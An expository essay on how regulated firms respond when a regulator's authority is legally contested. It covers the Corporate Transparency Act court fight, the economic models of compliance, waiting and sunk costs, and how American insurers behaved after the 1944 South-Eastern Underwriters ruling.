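# How regulated firms behave when it is unclear who has authority over them

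## What changes for a firm when authority is in doubt

A firm faces contested authority when it has a duty on paper but others dispute whether the body that imposed it had, or still has, the power to do so. About 32 million companies, nearly all of them American, entered this situation on 3 December 2024, when Amos Mazzant, a federal trial judge in Texas, blocked the Corporate Transparency Act nationwide. The Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to tell the US Treasury who ultimately owns or controls them. Companies formed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file. The lead plaintiff was Texas Top Cop Shop, a family-run retailer of firearms and tactical gear, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Blocked Nationwide by Texas Court* (2024). It and several co-plaintiffs argued that Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce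 does not extend to a company merely because it is incorporated.

The Texas order blocking the reporting duty had lasted less than three weeks when three appeal judges suspended it on 23 December, according to Business Law Today's *How FinCEN Stole Christmas* (2025). That brought the duty back, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gave the older companies until 13 January to file. The plaintiffs had complained that reviving the duty so close to the deadline would be an undue burden, but the judges replied that businesses had had nearly four years to prepare. On 26 December other judges of the same court restored the block. A company that had decided on the 22nd to wait until the new year had no duty to file that day, had three weeks to file on the 23rd, and had no duty again by the 27th.

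The gap period is the time between the event that puts authority in doubt and the ruling or statute that settles it. The risk a firm takes by ignoring a duty during this period depends on how the doubt arose.

### How authority comes into doubt

A court can rule that an official lacks a claimed power, as the Supreme Court did in its 2025–2026 term when it limited the president's power over tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court’s 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026) covers that decision. More often, a court finds a federal agency's rule unlawful, and the usual remedy is vacatur, which cancels the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) sets out the traditional view that vacatur acts on the rule and not on the officials, so the rule loses its force against everyone, including firms that never went to court.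 Firms then no longer have to comply unless a higher court restores the rule or the agency writes a new one with a sounder legal basis. Sometimes, though, judges leave an unlawful rule in force while the agency repairs it, and a firm that stopped complying on the day of the ruling would be breaking the law.

Disputing an agency's authority has become easier since 2024. For forty years US courts applied Chevron deference, accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026) lists the case that ended this doctrine, *Loper Bright*, alongside *Corner Post*, in which the Supreme Court moved the start of the time limit for challenging a rule to the point when the rule first injures the plaintiff. A new company can therefore challenge a rule older than itself, so rules that an industry had long treated as settled can be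 disputed again.

A court can also suspend a rule before it reaches a final decision, mainly through an injunction or a stay. An injunction is an order that forbids someone, often a regulator, to do something, such as enforce a law. A preliminary injunction does this while the case is still running. A stay suspends a rule, or a lower court's judgment, while a case is being decided. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case, the Supreme Court explained that an injunction directs a person's conduct, while a stay works by "temporarily suspending the source of authority to act". To get a stay, an applicant must make a strong showing that it will probably win and show that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court then weighs the harm to others and the public interest.

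A stay can also restore a duty by suspending another court's order that blocked it. In *McHenry v. Texas Top Cop Shop*, the Supreme Court stayed Judge Mazzant's injunction on 23 January 2025, but companies still did not have to file immediately because a second nationwide order from another Texas case remained in effect.

Suspending a legal duty can leave firms unsure of their liability for missed deadlines. FinCEN told companies in December 2024 that they would not be liable for failing to file while the injunction was in force. That assurance covered only the injunction period, and Business Law Today warned that companies already late before 3 December were "not exonerated". It added that the deadline for reports due during the injunction would depend on any leniency from FinCEN or a court.

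When one firm defeats a rule in court, its competitors may still have to follow it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that injunctions reaching beyond the parties to a lawsuit probably exceed the power Congress gave the federal courts, except where the plaintiffs could not otherwise get complete relief. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of one bank that defeats a capital rule covering all banks. If courts applied the same limit to vacatur, which sets a rule aside, only the winning bank would be free of the rule. It is unsettled whether they will. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reports that judges still set aside and stay agency rules for everyone, and Sohoni's *In CASA You Missed It* (2026) lists class actions and suits by associations and states among the other routes to broad relief that survived. A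 contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, reads *CASA* as forbidding vacatur where a narrower order would give the plaintiff complete relief.

The scope of a court's block matters to a firm that has not sued. On 23 December 2024, one of three appeal judges would have kept the block only for the plaintiffs, including members of the National Federation of Independent Business, a trade association that had joined the suit, and only if the government learned who those members were. Under that order, a company could have gained protection by identifying itself to the regulator as one that might not file.

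A firm may also be unsure whether state or federal law governs it. Under the US Constitution, federal law displaces state law where the two conflict, which is called preemption. A 1944 Supreme Court ruling that put insurance within reach of federal law raised the question of preemption for that whole industry, and American states and the federal government now dispute who may regulate the developers of advanced AI. A federal official's opinion that a state law is preempted does not remove the law. Unless Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, has displaced the law, firms must still comply, and the state's attorney general can sue them until a court orders otherwise. A firm that wrongly assumed the law was preempted may owe penalties for the whole time it did not comply. Some federal statutes allow a waiver, which is federal permission for a state to keep a rule that federal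 law would otherwise displace. California's stricter emission limits for new cars depend on one. If the federal government withdraws the waiver, the rule stays in the state's code but the state cannot enforce it. The rule can become enforceable again if a court or a later administration restores the waiver.

Finally, an agency can stop defending or enforcing its own rule. Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would no longer enforce the Corporate Transparency Act against US citizens and domestic companies. For the next three weeks the statute and rule both remained in place, so every company that had not filed could have faced penalties if Treasury had changed its mind. Federal law generally gives the government five years to seek a civil fine, which is longer than a presidential term. Some other statutes, including the Clean Air Act, also let private citizens sue violators, so firms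 can face lawsuits even while the agency is not enforcing the rule.

Treasury then exempted all domestic companies in an interim rule of 26 March 2025, which left about 20,000 foreign ones covered, and made the exemption permanent in a final rule of August 2026. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that both rules rest on a clause in the Act that lets the Treasury secretary exempt companies whose reports would not serve the public interest. A domestic company now breaks no law by not filing, but a later secretary could write a different rule. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* says the Act is "not necessarily" finished for domestic companies.

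An agency's retreat can also keep the question of power from ever being settled. Orrick's *Eleventh Circuit upholds Corporate Transparency Act reporting rules* (2026) reports that one federal appeals court upheld the Act as constitutional, reversing an Alabama judge who had ruled for a different group of plaintiffs. In the summer of 2026 the government urged the Supreme Court not to take up the matter, arguing that its own new rule might leave nothing to decide. The Court turned down both challenges on 5 October, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). Some states had wanted a ruling because an exemption is easier to undo than a judgment. They had warned that the Act "could spring back to life" under another administration, according to Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act Challenges Still Pending as SCOTUS Term Wraps Up*.

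### What a firm can do

A firm in the gap period has five responses open to it, and it can combine them.

- Keep complying. A company sends in its ownership report in late December 2024, when FinCEN accepts reports but cannot demand them. This is voluntary compliance: meeting a duty during a time when nobody can enforce it.
- Wait. Two days after the Texas ruling Kearney, Radloff and Taylor (2024), in *Nationwide Injunction Halts Corporate Transparency Act Enforcement*, told their law firm's clients that companies across the country could "pause" their work on the reports.
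- Roll back. An employer that raised salaries to satisfy a new overtime rule lowers them again after a court blocks the rule.
- Sue. Texas Top Cop Shop did, and thousands of small businesses got the benefit through a trade association without hiring a lawyer of their own.
- Pick the friendlier authority. A prediction market, where people trade on the outcome of events, registers with the federal commodities regulator and argues that state gambling law no longer applies to it.

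The firm's realistic options depend on how far it had gone toward complying when the doubt arose. A firm that has not started can save the whole expense by waiting, while one that has already complied can save only the running costs. The money it has already spent on meeting the duty is a sunk compliance cost, which it cannot recover if the duty disappears. A firm can comply while it sues, and it can sometimes obtain a standstill agreement, in which the regulator promises not to enforce the duty against it while the lawsuit is pending.

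### Why a budget cut is a different question

Enforcement also lapses for more ordinary reasons. If a legislature cuts an agency's budget and the agency loses a third of its inspectors, inspections fall. The agency has the same powers and the same conduct is still illegal, but firms are less likely to get caught. A firm that takes advantage of this has good reason to keep quiet about it.

When authority is in doubt, a firm can say openly that it is not complying, because it claims it has no duty to comply. Its risk depends on one ruling, which will usually decide the matter for its competitors too and can apply to the period before it was issued. Hiring more inspectors would not settle whether the duty is valid. Studies of inspection cuts show how firms respond to a lower chance of detection, so they are a poor guide to how firms respond to a duty that may turn out to be void.

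Contested authority and budget cuts can look alike from outside. Treasury's announcement of March 2025 is a case of contested authority, because the department publicly disowned the duty while courts were still considering whether Congress could impose it. An agency that quietly opens fewer cases should be grouped with the budget cuts.

### Why behaviour is hard to measure

Public statements will tend to overstate how much firms comply voluntarily and understate how often they stop. A company can easily say it will keep meeting a standard, and outsiders can seldom check. A company that drops the standard has no reason to announce it. Law firms publish many alerts, but these record what lawyers advised, and some clients will have done something else.

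A company that did not file in December 2024 may have been responding to Judge Mazzant's decision to block the Act, but it may also have had other reasons. It may have expected repeal, since four weeks before the ruling voters had elected an administration whose allies had called for an end to the Act. Congress was also considering a one-year extension for older companies that month, and dropped it only at the last stage. Many owners had probably never heard of the requirement. On the other hand, two other federal judges had refused to block the Act that autumn, which gave companies a reason to file. The quick reversals make the ruling's effect even harder to isolate, because a monthly count of filings for December mixes days on which the duty applied with days on which it did not.

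The rules that courts block are an unrepresentative sample. Somebody has to dislike a rule enough to pay for a lawsuit and think it legally weak enough to lose, so rules that firms would follow anyway rarely reach a judge. Plaintiffs also look for a sympathetic court, a practice the Justice Department has complained about for years in arguing against nationwide orders. If firms abandon a blocked rule quickly, that may be partly because they were already eager to abandon it. They might be more likely to keep following an ordinary safety rule if a court blocked it.

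No single kind of evidence overcomes all of these problems. Economic theory can predict which way a firm should lean given its costs and the odds of a ruling, but not how large the effect will be. Case histories show the order of events and sometimes the motives, for one industry at a time and with no comparison group. Causal studies, which compare firms that a ruling affected with similar firms that it did not, come closest to isolating the ruling's effect, and their results hold most securely for the rule studied. Counts of filings record what firms do rather than what they say, but they rarely reveal why a firm filed. Surveys can uncover motives and plans, though what people report usually differs somewhat from what they do. Court data can show how often agencies lose, which helps a firm judge its odds, but not how firms respond to those odds. The published safety documents and lawsuits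 of AI developers show what the companies have promised and what their lawyers argue, but what happens inside the companies is harder to see.

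## Theory: when it pays to comply, wait or stop

Economists usually treat compliance as a comparison between what a firm saves by breaking a rule and what it can expect to lose if it is caught. Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment gave this comparison its modern form. When authority is contested, the comparison has two more terms.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a firm could save $1 million (c) by ignoring a duty in an ordinary year, when nobody disputes the regulator's power. The regulator has an even chance of detecting the breach (p = 0.5), and the penalty (F) is $4 million. The expected penalty is p·F, or $2 million, which is twice the saving, so the firm complies. This assumes the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it regards a certain loss of $2 million and an even chance of losing $4 million as equally bad.

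When authority is in doubt, the firm has two more ways to escape the penalty. The courts may rule that the regulator never had the power, so let q be the chance that they uphold it. Even a regulator that wins may be unable to punish what firms did during the gap period, perhaps because an injunction covered them or the agency promised leniency. Let g be the chance that it can. The firm pays only if all of these chances go against it, so they multiply, and the expected penalty becomes q·g·p·F. Other losses do not depend on the law at all: customers leave, insurers charge more, staff resign, the firm's reputation suffers. Call these R. The firm keeps complying when

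R + q·g·p·F > c

Suppose the firm thinks the regulator has a 60% chance of winning in court (q = 0.6) and that there is a 50% chance of later punishment for the gap period (g = 0.5). The expected penalty falls from $2 million to $0.6 million. The firm now stops complying unless R exceeds $0.4 million.

The chance of later punishment matters as much as the chance that the regulator wins in court. If the firm were sure that the regulator, if it won, could punish the whole gap period (g = 1), it would keep complying at any q above one half, even with no outside pressure. With g at 0.5, the expected penalty would be only $1 million even if the regulator were certain to win, which only equals the saving. FinCEN's assurance about missed ownership reports brought g close to zero for the days of the injunction. When g is zero, the expected penalty is zero whatever the court is likely to decide. Whether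 a regulator can punish gap-period conduct depends on the statute and the kind of court order.

The same arithmetic shows why a budget cut usually affects compliance less than legal doubt does. If an agency loses a third of its inspectors and therefore detects a third fewer violations, this firm's expected penalty is still about $1.3 million, so it complies. Detection would have to fall from 50% to 15% to match the effect of the legal doubt. A court ruling also changes q for every firm on the same day, so the model predicts that many firms will stop complying at once, beginning with those that save the most.

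Only savings that are still available count towards c. If the firm had already spent $700,000 of the $1 million on equipment before the court stepped in, stopping would save it only the remaining $300,000. The expected penalty of $600,000 would then be enough to keep it complying.

### The value of waiting

Many duties require a firm to build something it cannot turn back into cash. Such a firm can comply, refuse, or put off the decision until the court rules.

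A power company, for example, may have to fit a scrubber, a device that strips pollutants from chimney gas. The scrubber costs $10 million today and would cost $11 million after the ruling, and the company again puts the chance that the rule survives at 0.6. Waiting costs $6.6 million on average, less than the $10 million for building now, so the company waits. If rushed construction and lost output would raise the total cost after the ruling to $20 million, waiting costs $12 million on average and the company builds now. Building now is cheaper on average only if delay would raise the total above about $16.7 million, two thirds more than today's cost.

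Comparing the cost of building now with the expected loss from never building can mislead a company, because it leaves out the cheaper option of building later if necessary. Suppose that a company without a scrubber would lose a plant worth $25 million if the court upheld the rule. The expected loss is $15 million, more than the scrubber's $10 million cost, so this comparison favors building now even though waiting is cheaper. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" ignores the value of keeping the choice open, and that this value can be large under ordinary assumptions. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the general theory in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*.

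Linn, Burtraw and McCormack (2016), in *The Supreme Court's Stay of the Clean Power Plan*, applied that theory to a rule in litigation. The Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), aimed to cut power plants' carbon dioxide emissions to about a third below their 2005 level by 2030. Power plants had no obligations under it until 2022. An owner who would close a coal plant only if the rule survived has reason to wait for the courts to decide. If the owner closes the plant now and the courts strike down the rule, restarting the plant will be very expensive. The reason to wait is especially strong during a lawsuit because, unlike uncertainty about fuel prices, legal uncertainty has an expected end date.

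The Supreme Court stayed the EPA's Clean Power Plan by five votes to four on 9 February 2016, before any court had ruled on its legality. The justices' earlier memos, published in The New York Times' *Read the Supreme Court's Shadow Papers* (2026), show that they disagreed about whether companies would act before the courts ruled. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that companies had to start at once to be ready for 2022, and that once a utility had acted, its steps were "not likely to be undone". He cited the EPA's projection that the rule would reduce coal production for power by 2% in 2016. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that she could not imagine a company shutting a coal plant in anticipation of state regulations that might never require it.

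Both positions fit the model, but they differ on how much delay would cost. Roberts thought that companies could not wait, and some industry testimony supports him. *Short Circuited* (McKinley, 2025) quotes the head of the utility group Fortis, who told investors in 2015 that nobody could find a site for a transmission line in under five years and that the company was already acting on its coal fleet ahead of the plan. That remark does not show what Fortis would have done without the rule. Linn and colleagues argue that companies could comply in the early years by running gas plants more and coal plants less, a change they could make and reverse quickly. Their modelling put the plan's cost at close to zero until 2025. Kagan and the economists have the stronger argument on plant closures, the industry's main complaint, because an owner with six years to comply gains little by closing early.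 Roberts's point is stronger for projects with long lead times, although the early spending on those is mostly for planning.

Waiting can make compliance more expensive and cause postponed work to bunch up. *A Pyrrhic Victory at the Supreme Court*, published by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future in the week of the stay, argued that legal uncertainty would raise the eventual cost of the plan if it survived. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, modelled firms facing a possible one-time change in tax policy and found that they stop investing until the matter is settled, then carry out their shelved projects in a burst. If firms treat a contested rule the same way, they would hold back investment during the lawsuit and rush to invest once a court upholds the rule.

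A firm that has to buy equipment anyway faces a different choice. McKinley gives the example of a plant owner choosing between a scrubber that meets today's standard and a slightly more expensive one that would also meet a stricter future standard. Suppose they cost $8 million and $9 million, and the owner would have to replace the cheaper one if the courts upheld the stricter rule. At q = 0.6, buying the cheaper one costs $8 million plus an expected $5.4 million for the replacement. The owner should buy the better scrubber straight away, even if the rule has only a 12% chance of surviving. The result reverses if the stricter rule exempts existing plants, because the owner can then install the cheaper scrubber and keep it.

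### When the money is already spent

How much firms keep complying after a court strikes down a rule depends on when the court acts. Once the power company has built its $10 million scrubber, a ruling against the rule lets it save perhaps $500,000 a year in running costs by switching the scrubber off. A modest expected penalty or some pressure from neighbours may be enough to keep it running. Removing the scrubber would also cost money.

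Roberts's example was the EPA's limits on mercury from power plants, which the Supreme Court held in June 2015 violated the Clean Air Act. The next day the agency said it was still on track to cut the pollution, partly because "the majority of power plants are already in compliance or well on their way". Roberts complained that, without a stay, the agency had effectively implemented a programme that the Court had found unlawful. The example is imperfect, because an appeals court then left the mercury rule in force while the EPA repaired it, so plant owners were never free to switch off their equipment. But it does show that the industry had spent the money to comply before the justices ruled. The carbon plan, which the Court suspended almost six years before power plants had to meet any limit, had led to much less spending.

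Firms should be less likely to keep complying after a duty lapses if its costs are mainly recurring. An employer can reverse a pay rise or stop filing a report at almost any time and save nearly the full cost from that day on.

### Doubt about what the rule requires

So far the firm has known its duty and doubted only whether that duty is valid. Often the duty's content is also unclear, which can lead a firm to do more than the law requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled a firm that must choose its conduct, such as how much to pollute, before it knows what limit a court will set.

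Let L be the total harm that the firm's pollution does and H the chance that a court finds the firm over the line. A liable firm pays for all the harm, so it expects to pay H·L. Now suppose that the firm pollutes at the level that is best for society, where the last tonne is worth as much to the firm as the harm it does. The firm's gain from one more tonne is then

(1 − H)·L′ − H′·L

where L′ is the harm that the extra tonne does and H′ is the amount by which it raises the chance of liability. The left-hand part is harm for which the firm may never have to pay, and it encourages the firm to pollute more. The right-hand part encourages restraint, because each tonne that the firm cuts makes it less likely to pay anything at all.

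Suppose the total harm is $1 million, an extra tonne of pollution adds $100,000 of harm, and the chance of liability is one half. On average, the firm avoids paying for $50,000 of the extra harm. If the tonne also raises the chance of liability by ten percentage points, it adds another $100,000 to the firm's expected bill. That is more than the $50,000 it avoids, so the firm does best to pollute less than the ideal amount. If the tonne raises the chance by only two points, it adds just $20,000, and the firm pollutes too much.

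The over-compliance occurs because liability jumps when a firm exceeds the permitted level. Calfee and Craswell also considered courts that charge a firm only for the harm beyond that level. A firm slightly over the limit then owes almost nothing, so the over-compliance disappears and uncertainty only weakens compliance.

The two economists did not model doubt about authority, but their formula extends to it. Cutting pollution can lower the chance that a court finds the firm in breach, but not the chance that the regulator wins the lawsuit over its own powers. In the ten-point example, cutting a tonne saved the firm $150,000 in expected damages and cost it $100,000. With q at 0.6 and g at 0.5, the saving shrinks to $45,000, so a firm that had been doing more than the law required now does less. Doubt about validity alone therefore gives no reason to over-comply. A firm may still partly comply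 if it expects a court to uphold a narrower version of the rule.

Uncertainty can also harm firms enough that they will make sacrifices to end it. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that greater uncertainty raises the risk that the regulator will object to a firm's conduct, but brings little benefit when the firm turns out to have exceeded the requirement by a wide margin. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they conclude that uncertainty harms firms when regulators focus on the largest departures from the law. This would explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and sometimes accept stricter rules in exchange for clarity. During a gap period, such companies might prefer a single demanding regulator to years of litigation between two.

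### Using an asset while it lasts

A rule can make conduct worse before it takes effect. Economists call this the green paradox, and McKinley traces it to Hans-Werner Sinn's 2008 work and Harold Hotelling's 1931 theory of exhaustible resources. If a government moves a ban on coal power from twenty years away to ten, mining companies have half the time to sell their coal, so they sell more each year. The price falls, and power plants burn more coal now.

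McKinley adds a second mechanism, which is plant wear. Generating power wears a plant out, and it wears out faster when operators keep raising and lowering its output. An owner normally spreads this wear over the plant's remaining life. If a ban is due in ten years, any life left in the plant after that date is worthless, so an owner who had planned to use it up evenly over twenty years has reason to run the plant about twice as hard. Doubt about the rule weakens this incentive, since the plant may be allowed to keep running after that date.

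A stay removes much of the threat and gives the owner a reason to conserve the plant again. McKinley found that coal plants emitted less after the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan. The deterrence model predicts the opposite for a duty that already binds, because suspending it lowers the expected penalty for no longer complying. The effect of a stay therefore depends on whether the court acts before or after the deadline.

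The paradox may be weak in some industries. Many American utilities can pass their fuel costs on to customers, so they have less reason to burn more coal when it gets cheaper. Soon after the stay, Linn and colleagues expected no effect on coal consumption before 2022.

### Losses that do not depend on the law

In all these models, the law gives firms most of their reason to comply, and R supplies the rest. *Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) gives R a much larger role. The study covered 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and included about 70 interviews with managers, regulators and activists. On average, the mills discharged only 37% of the water pollutants that their permits allowed. One had spent $13 million on odour control that no law required, because neighbours complained about the smell. For that mill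 R was evidently above $13 million, and a court ruling on the regulator's powers would have made no difference.

In their account, a company needs a social licence as well as a legal one, meaning that the people around it must find its conduct acceptable. Managers at one mill said they feared the public and the media more than legal penalties. Another manager compared goodwill to a bank balance that a company draws on after a spill. Such a company might keep meeting a suspended duty because its neighbours, customers and staff still expect it to.

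The study is only partly reassuring about a gap period, because none of the mills' legal duties had been suspended and some of the mills' restraint depended on those duties. Mills kept well below their permit limits partly as a margin of safety, which a firm needs less when nobody can enforce the limits.

Public pressure also relied on law. In New Zealand a statute gave residents the right to challenge a mill's permit, and managers became more responsive once a dispute could delay their projects for years. A Canadian province published a list of mills with recurring violations. If a court suspends a duty to disclose, outsiders lose the information they need to object, and R falls along with q.

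Competition limits what companies will do voluntarily. The paper company Champion spent $330 million on a mill in North Carolina and cut the mill's chlorinated emissions far below the level the EPA eventually required. Pulp prices then fell while the mill had much higher capital costs than its rivals, and Champion sold it in 1999. Gunningham and colleagues conclude that investors will not support very expensive measures of this kind unless regulation forces competitors to spend as well. During a gap period, companies cannot count on regulation to do this.

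Social pressure also varies with how visible the harm is and how much the neighbours depend on the firm. A mill on a city waterfront, in view of downtown offices, performed far better than one in a small company town in the same state under the same law. The researchers did not choose their mills at random and could not quantify social pressure, so such comparisons are only suggestive. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), by the same researchers as the mill study, concluded that norms and social pressure were not enough in the trucking industry. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found social pressure generally weak and conventional regulation still essential.

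Managers' convictions also matter, and the kind of conviction could determine whether a firm keeps complying when a rule loses its force. A manager who complies out of respect for the law has little reason to continue once a court has cancelled the rule, but one who believes it is wrong for a mill to poison a river still has the same reason to comply.

### Predictions to test

The models disagree about what firms do in a gap period, and records of firms' conduct can help to decide between them.

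| Idea | What firms should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Stop complying soon after a court blocks a duty that already binds, especially if they expect no later punishment | Firms safe from later punishment comply as much as firms at risk of it |
| Sunk cost | Keep equipment they have already paid for, but undo recurring costs such as higher pay | Firms remove working equipment as readily as they reverse pay rises |
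| Option value | Postpone irreversible spending until the ruling, then catch up if the rule survives | Firms keep building at the same pace throughout the lawsuit, even where delay is cheap |
| Uncertain standards | Exceed a vague duty when slight breaches bring large penalties, but not when only its validity is in doubt | Firms exceed a clear duty because its validity is in doubt |
| Green paradox | Use a threatened asset harder before the deadline, and ease off if a court suspends the rule | A stay leaves use of the asset unchanged or increases it |
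| Social licence | Keep complying where the harm is visible and outsiders can check | Well-known firms under close public scrutiny stop as quickly as obscure ones |

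## Case histories: insurers after 1944 and prediction markets today

In the 1940s, it was unclear who had authority over American insurers. The period is unusually well documented because the main duty in dispute was a tax, and the courts recorded who had paid it. Companies that run prediction markets are in a similar dispute now. Firms in both industries have argued that federal power leaves states with no authority over them, but they have behaved very differently while waiting for an answer.

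### How the states' power over insurance came into doubt

The states' authority over insurance rested on an 1869 Supreme Court decision about Samuel Paul, a Virginia agent for several New York fire insurers. Virginia required out-of-state companies to deposit bonds with its treasurer before their agents could get a licence. Paul would not meet that condition and sold a policy anyway. He appealed against his conviction, arguing that only Congress could regulate commerce between the states. The justices held that "issuing a policy of insurance is not a transaction of commerce".

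For the next 75 years the states regulated insurance alone. They licensed companies and agents, set reserve requirements, prescribed the wording of policies and taxed premiums. The premium taxes brought them about $123 million in 1943, according to the Supreme Court of Kansas in *Aetna Insurance v. Hobbs* (1945). Many states taxed out-of-state insurers on their premiums and local insurers on some other, often lighter, basis. Courts read the Constitution's commerce clause as forbidding states to discriminate against interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. That rule did not apply to insurance, because insurance did not count as commerce.

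Fire insurers used the same doctrine to keep the federal government away. *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944) concerned an association of nearly 200 insurers that held 90% of the fire insurance sold by shareholder-owned companies in six southern states. Prosecutors accused the members of jointly fixing premiums and organising boycotts against insurers, agents and customers outside the arrangement. The companies' defence was that the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, applies to commerce and that insurance was not commerce. They did not argue that such conduct would be lawful in another trade. On 5 June 1944 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their defence by four votes to three, with two justices taking no part.

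The ruling cancelled no state law. Justice Hugo Black, for the majority, called it "exaggerated" to think that the Sherman Act would invalidate many state insurance laws, and he treated long-standing state regulation as a strong reason to uphold it where Congress had not acted. The dissenters expected worse. Chief Justice Harlan Stone noted that the government conceded that statutes in at least five states would fall, and he foresaw "a flood of litigation". Justice Robert Jackson agreed that insurance was commerce in fact, but thought Congress should change the rule, because it can announce a change in advance and set a starting date, while a court ruling reaches back to past taxes, refunds and even criminal liability. He thought it would take "a generation of litigation" to find out which state laws had survived. TIME's *The States Lose* reported that the Court had brushed aside the pleas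 of 35 governors.

An insurer therefore had the same state duties on 6 June as on 4 June, but it now had a reasonable argument that the state could no longer impose some of them.

### Who paid, who protested and who refused

Prudential, a life insurer based in New Jersey, had sold policies in Indiana since 1903 and had paid the state's 3% premium tax every year without objection. The tax on its 1944 business came to $452,357.44. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State v. Prudential Ins. Co. of Am* (1945) records that the company exchanged letters with the state auditor, who indicated that the state would seek penalties and challenge Prudential's right to do business if it did not pay. Prudential paid under protest, formally objecting to preserve its claim to a refund, and then sued to get the money back.

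The basic calculation in the theory of compliance explains why Prudential did not simply refuse to pay. Detection was certain, since an auditor would notice a missing payment from a company with 53 district offices in the state. The fine was only $100 a day after a month's grace, but the state could also take away Prudential's licence, and its Indiana premiums in 1944 came to $23.6 million, about 52 times the tax. Even a small chance that the courts would uphold the tax made refusal too risky.

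Paying under protest was also cheap because the money could be refunded. The trial judge sided with Prudential and ordered Indiana to return the whole sum with about 2% interest. Had that judgment stood, the company would have lost little beyond its legal fees. A power company that builds a scrubber under a doubtful rule cannot get a refund if the rule is struck down. During a gap period, firms are therefore likely to comply more often with duties to pay money than with duties to build something or change how they work. A firm may also pay while suing, so its payment is weak evidence that it accepts the regulator's power.

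Indiana's highest court rejected Prudential's argument in December 1945. It held that the 1944 ruling had not by itself invalidated the states' insurance laws, and it listed seven other decisions from that year that supported this conclusion.

Prudential took the same argument to courts in at least four other states. It paid Mississippi's tax for the second half of 1944 under protest and asked for a refund, which officials refused. It also litigated in Michigan, Kansas and South Carolina. The South Carolina tax for 1944 was $19,676.94, a trivial amount for a company that collected $681 million in premiums that year. But 29 states taxed the premiums of out-of-state insurers, so a win in one could have been worth a great deal in the others. A company that operates in every state has far more reason to test a regulator's authority than a local company.

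Kansas is the only state whose court counted the insurers that did not contest the premium tax. Sixteen out-of-state companies withheld the tax on their 1944 business and asked the state's highest court to order the insurance commissioner to license them anyway. Six more joined them. The other 457 companies paid a total of $1,142,996.49 without protest and received their licences for the year. Fewer than one company in twenty contested the tax. The 457 payments came to about 94% of the premium tax that Kansas had collected in 1943, so Kansas continued to collect the revenue that Jackson feared the states would lose.

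The average payer owed about $2,500, too little to justify a lawsuit but enough to justify a letter of protest, because taxpayers who pay without objecting generally cannot recover the money later. Yet 457 companies did not protest, which suggests that most of them thought the tax valid or did not much mind paying it. They may not have minded because, according to the Supreme Court of Kansas, insurers allowed for the tax when they set their premiums, so their customers had already covered it. For the same reason, the court described letting the 22 challengers keep the money as "unjust enrichment".

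The timing of the Kansas count weakens it as evidence about a gap period. The tax fell due on 1 May 1945, more than seven weeks after Congress passed a law to support the states. By then the insurers' doubts were largely gone, and the challengers had to argue that Congress, too, had exceeded its powers. Prudential's Indiana payment at the end of February 1945 is better evidence of what a firm did while the question was open, but the case covers only one of the 108 out-of-state life insurers doing business in Indiana.

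Court records describe the firms that fought in detail, with figures that are reliable because both sides stipulated to them, but a company that kept filing its forms and paying its taxes left no judgment. Without the Kansas court's footnote, a historian working from case reports would find Prudential in cases from five states and might conclude that the whole industry had resisted.

The reports are also a poor guide to what firms believed. In the nineteenth century, out-of-state insurers argued that their business was interstate commerce, to escape state regulation. In 1944 the fire insurers argued that it was not, to escape the Sherman Act. Within months, other insurers argued that it was, to escape state taxes. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in *Prudential v. Benjamin* (1946) that "the versatility with which argument inverts state and national power" came from more than self-interest,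 though self-interest was plainly part of it.

The Kansas plaintiffs argued that the 1944 ruling had thrown all the state's insurance statutes into confusion, but they asked to be excused only from taxes and fees. The dissenting judge, who would have ruled for them, noted that they meant to comply with every other Kansas law. The majority observed that insurers stressed state supervision when selling policies. A company that tells customers the state checks its solvency gains nothing by saying the state has no power to check it. This fits the idea of a social licence, except that the pressure came from what the firm was selling, not from neighbours or activists.

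A few people did test the licensing rules. Robertson, an agent convicted of selling policies in California for an insurer the state had not admitted, argued that the 1944 ruling made him immune from state regulation. He was appealing a criminal conviction because, unlike Prudential, he had not complied first and then sought a refund.

### Congress repairs the states' authority

Fire insurers sought help from Congress before they lost in court. At their request, members introduced a bill in September 1943 to exempt insurance entirely from the antitrust laws. It passed the House but not the Senate. After the ruling, the state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), proposed a different bill. That bill became the McCarran-Ferguson Act on 9 March 1945, nine months after the ruling.

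In the Act, Congress declared that state regulation and taxation of insurance were in the public interest, and that courts should not treat its silence as a barrier to them. This answered the commerce clause objection to state authority over insurance. Congress also reversed the usual order of preemption, so that a federal statute does not displace a state insurance law unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance.

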